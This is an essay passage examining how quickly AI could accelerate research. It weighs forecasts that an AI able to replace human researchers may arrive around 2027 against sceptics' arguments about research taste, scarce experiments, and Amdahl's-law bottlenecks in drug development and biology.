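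Language models can also forecast results that no simple curve describes. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) trained one to judge which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. It was right for 77% of pairs from papers published after its original training data ended. Models without this training did no better than guessing. The trained model scored 64% on ideas about language processing, where human experts scored 49%, and also 64% on a small set of unpublished ideas.

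If a company had 100 such pairs and tested only the idea the model ranked higher in each, it would halve its experiments and keep the better idea in 77 pairs, compared with 50 if it chose at random. At 64% accuracy, the gain over chance is about half as large. Such predictions are useful for choosing which experiments to run first, but a company that relied on them instead of experiments would lose many of its best ideas.

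### Can taste make up for scarce experiments?

The case for very rapid progress requires AI's research taste to be improving quickly, even if AI isn't good at research today. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in November after METR's assessment. They estimate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

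They then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In these, an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers typically arrives in February 2027. A simple extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and other methods give dates up to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues now all think such an AI will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

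Their strongest point is that progress was faster than they expected, even though their model already included scarce experiments and ideas that become harder to find. A sixfold improvement in experiments is also not necessarily the limit. AI could stop bad runs early, design smaller experiments, combine evidence from thousands of past ones and move to research that needs fewer chips.

However, they don't measure taste directly. In the simulations that match METR's estimate, AI typically had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That result follows from the overall acceleration and the model's assumptions about how coding and taste produce it. If faster coding explains more of the gain than in the model, AI's taste could be much lower. The results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues make this plausible, although they come from older AI models.

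The sceptics' best argument is that taste itself comes from experiments. Researchers learn which ideas tend to work by watching many succeed or fail. As the field changes, some of that experience goes out of date, and replacing it requires new experiments. Reading every paper could give an AI a large one-time head start. Sceptics can also accept a big gain from choosing experiments better and still expect progress to slow afterwards, because a company can eliminate its wasted runs only once, while the remaining ideas keep getting harder.

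The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far taste can improve and whether small experiments are a good enough guide to large ones. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adds a third issue by splitting taste into two abilities. The first is judging whether an improvement in a small run will carry over to a large one, which companies can train AI to do because the large run eventually shows whether the judgment was right. The second is judging whether a better score reflects something people value. This resembles predictive validity in drug research and is much harder to train because nobody has a quick, reliable measure of the final outcome.

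If both abilities improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, ronbodkin's model forecasts an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If judgement about what to measure improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. Weak judgement could therefore add about 20 months even if everything else goes quickly. The slower rate is an assumption, so this is not evidence that progress will be delayed. Even the later date would mean very fast progress by historical standards.

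### From computer runs to laboratories and clinics

Success in AI research would not guarantee equally fast progress elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known optimistic case for biology in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicting that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Amodei accepts that cells and animals grow at their own speed and that some experiments have to happen in sequence, and asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are limited. Amodei calls this the marginal returns to intelligence.

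Amodei thinks these returns are high because a few discoveries, many of them new tools and measurement methods, drive much of biology's progress. Scientists discovered CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s, for example, but took about 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. More talented researchers might have made the connection sooner. This argument goes beyond the three levers, since a new tool can raise throughput or provide a more valid test, as replicons did in the search for hepatitis C drugs.

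Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on what surrounds the research, arguing in November 2026 that AI will keep improving quickly but that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Hospitals have to train their staff, regulators have to examine the evidence and patients have to agree to take part in trials, and better experiments do little to shorten these steps.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the consequence:

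speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the improved stage used to take, and s is how many times faster that stage becomes. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years to find the compound and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes the search six times faster, the search takes four months, and the whole project becomes only 1.2 times faster. An instantaneous search would raise this to 1.25. If the improved stage had taken 80% of the time, the same sixfold gain would have made the project three times faster.

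When each stage takes half of the time, the law is the same as the bottleneck formula with ρ = −1, and both have a ceiling of two. In effect, pessimists about AI research expect it to resemble a drug project, in which one stage has to wait for another, while optimists expect researchers to rearrange the work to need less of whatever is scarce.

But Amdahl's law covers only the time one project takes. If better choices raised the success rate of drug candidates in human trials from about 10% to 20%, the industry would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took just as long. Amodei's case is therefore strongest if AI can improve judgement about which candidates and tests to trust, and weaker if it only finds compounds faster.

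That kind of judgement may not carry over from AI research. Experiments run on computers give results within hours or weeks, developers can repeat them under nearly identical conditions, and a program can often score them, so an AI could practise on thousands. Biology has far fewer complete cases in which somebody chose an experiment, developed a drug and learned whether patients benefited. ronbodkin cites Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, much of the data needed for superintelligence will become available only as people use AI throughout the economy.

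Data interpretation is the most likely of the three to carry over to other fields, because statistics, programming, and the habits of repeating surprising results and looking for errors are much the same in any field. Experiment selection depends more on knowledge of a particular field. Knowing which changes tend to improve a language model does little to help a researcher judge which mouse model predicts whether a stroke treatment will work. Predictive models depend on the field's data, so AlphaFold2's success with proteins did not give biologists an equally good model of cells.
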